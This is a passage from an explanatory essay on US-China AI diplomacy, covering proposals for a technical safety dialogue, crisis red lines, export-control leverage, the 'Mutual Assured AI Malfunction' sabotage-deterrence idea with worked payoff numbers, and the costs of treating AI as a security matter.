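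### What should the US-China dialogue try to achieve?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a technical exchange. Specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models for risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and how they reduce those risks. The two sides would not trade concessions. Export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

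Their model is the nuclear promise of 2024. In their account, each government had its own reasons for keeping people in control, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. Sheehan similarly recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own benefit, whatever the other does. Technical discussions would help each side judge how well the other understands a danger, even if neither trusted the other's promises.

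This approach leaves little to cheat on. If holding back already serves each country's interests, sharing methods may be all they need. Sharing methods could also help if each country would hold back only when it expected the other to. But it would help much less in Chicken or a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a government can fully understand a danger and still gain by racing alone. Sheehan accepts that the approach might not be enough.

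Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants the two governments to create a crisis management mechanism with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is more than the next phase of talks can achieve. Some of these limits would be much harder to achieve than others. Both governments gain by keeping dangerous models from terrorists, but a limit on model theft would require a state that steals models to give up something valuable, and that state could break its promise and deny it.

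Talks meant for crises also have to continue during them. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' military maritime talks. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. But ChinaTalk notes that earlier incidents led to major pullbacks, including NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision of an American surveillance plane with a Chinese jet. The same could happen after an AI incident if either government suspected an attack.

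McGuire wants the United States and China to eventually reach AI agreements that constrain both, but he thinks China will not accept or honour them while it believes it can catch up. Writing before the May 2026 summit, he estimated that China was eight months behind and said that tighter export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its own promises for fear of being caught. Until then, he supports talks with China only about safety.

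McGuire estimates that AI capabilities double every four months, so an eight-month lead would make American models four times as capable as Chinese ones, and a 24-month lead would make them 64 times as capable. A gap that large might persuade China to negotiate, but it might also lead China to take more risks to catch up. The United States, meanwhile, would have little reason to limit its own models.

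The Cold War also gives reason to doubt that a weaker rival will accept limits. The Soviet Union rejected the freeze proposed in 1964, when it was well behind, and signed SALT I after it had largely caught up. Better satellites helped make SALT I possible too, but the timing is the opposite of what one would expect from McGuire's plan. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States.

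### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Some strategists would rely on states' fear of how rivals would respond, rather than on an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that bid aggressively for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might first secretly disrupt its training runs, then attack its data centres or power supply with malware, and finally bomb them. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

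The original payoffs show how reliable the threat would have to be. Suppose successful sabotage leaves both states with 1. A state that would otherwise earn 5 by racing alone will prefer the 3 from mutual restraint only if sabotage has at least a 50 per cent chance of succeeding. If its rival had a 70 per cent chance of noticing the project and then a 70 per cent chance of stopping it, the combined chance would be 49 per cent, which is slightly too low.

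The rival must also be willing to act. If its payoff from holding back alone is 0, successful sabotage gains it only 1, so an attempt with a 70 per cent chance of success is worth 0.7. If a war would reduce its payoff by 20, it should accept no more than a 3.5 per cent risk of starting one. If its payoff from holding back alone is −20, the same attempt is worth 14.7, and it could accept a risk of more than 70 per cent. The threat of sabotage is therefore most believable when a state thinks that losing the race would be disastrous, which is also when it has most reason to attack after a false alarm.

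Critics have focused on these problems. In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state following the sabotage strategy would have to attack first to stop a rival's research. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments could not observe each other's progress well enough, so they might miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

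Sabotage could also make inspection harder. A list of data centres that helped inspectors verify an agreement would also help saboteurs choose targets, so governments would have a reason to hide or disperse their chips. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would then apply even to a country that had kept every promise. But a government that feared sabotage might instead invite inspectors in to show that it was not racing. Its choice would probably depend on whether it trusted its rival to leave compliant projects alone.

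### The costs of calling AI a security matter

Secrecy can make a shared danger harder to manage. Sheehan warns that without information about the other country's testing and safeguards, leaders will assume that it has abandoned safety to win the race. Americans made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when many believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had very few, but the fear had already helped justify a large American build-up.

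Putting security officials in charge can also change what the talks are about. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the United States treated the 2024 Geneva talks mainly as a matter of national security and technology governance, while China seemed to see them partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, as it had seen climate talks. But trade negotiators run the current dialogue, so the feared takeover by defence ministries has not happened there.

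Security policy can also deny a rival protection against a danger both countries face. By July 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing was helping 150 organisations in 15 countries defend their systems against attacks that the company's Mythos model had made possible. None of them was Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and Anthropic had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but think it is politically impossible for now. Caution is reasonable because a model that finds flaws so they can be repaired can also be used to plan attacks.

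The effects can also spread to allies and ordinary customers. After the American government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic withdrew the model from all public use. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. A Chinese expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* warned against using security to justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers.

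Few experiments have tested whether security language itself reduces support for cooperation. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI arms race in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Participants read a nationalist argument for American leadership, a warning about the risks of an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no argument. They then rated two proposals, one for the United States to invest more in military AI and one for it to work hard with China to avoid an arms race. Only those who had read the warning supported cooperation significantly more than investment. Support for one proposal was almost unrelated to support for the other, so many people apparently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating.

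The result suggests that a message about shared danger can increase support for cooperation relative to military investment. Other kinds of security language may not have this effect, and people may respond differently now that they use AI themselves.

Research on climate change gives more reason for caution. In a 2012 study, Teresa Myers and colleagues showed 1,127 Americans articles that presented climate change as an environmental, public health or national security problem. The health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful, while the security article may have angered people who already doubted climate change. But the experiment measured emotions, not support for a treaty, and the reactions of Americans who doubt climate change are weak evidence of how Chinese or American officials would decide whether to limit AI.
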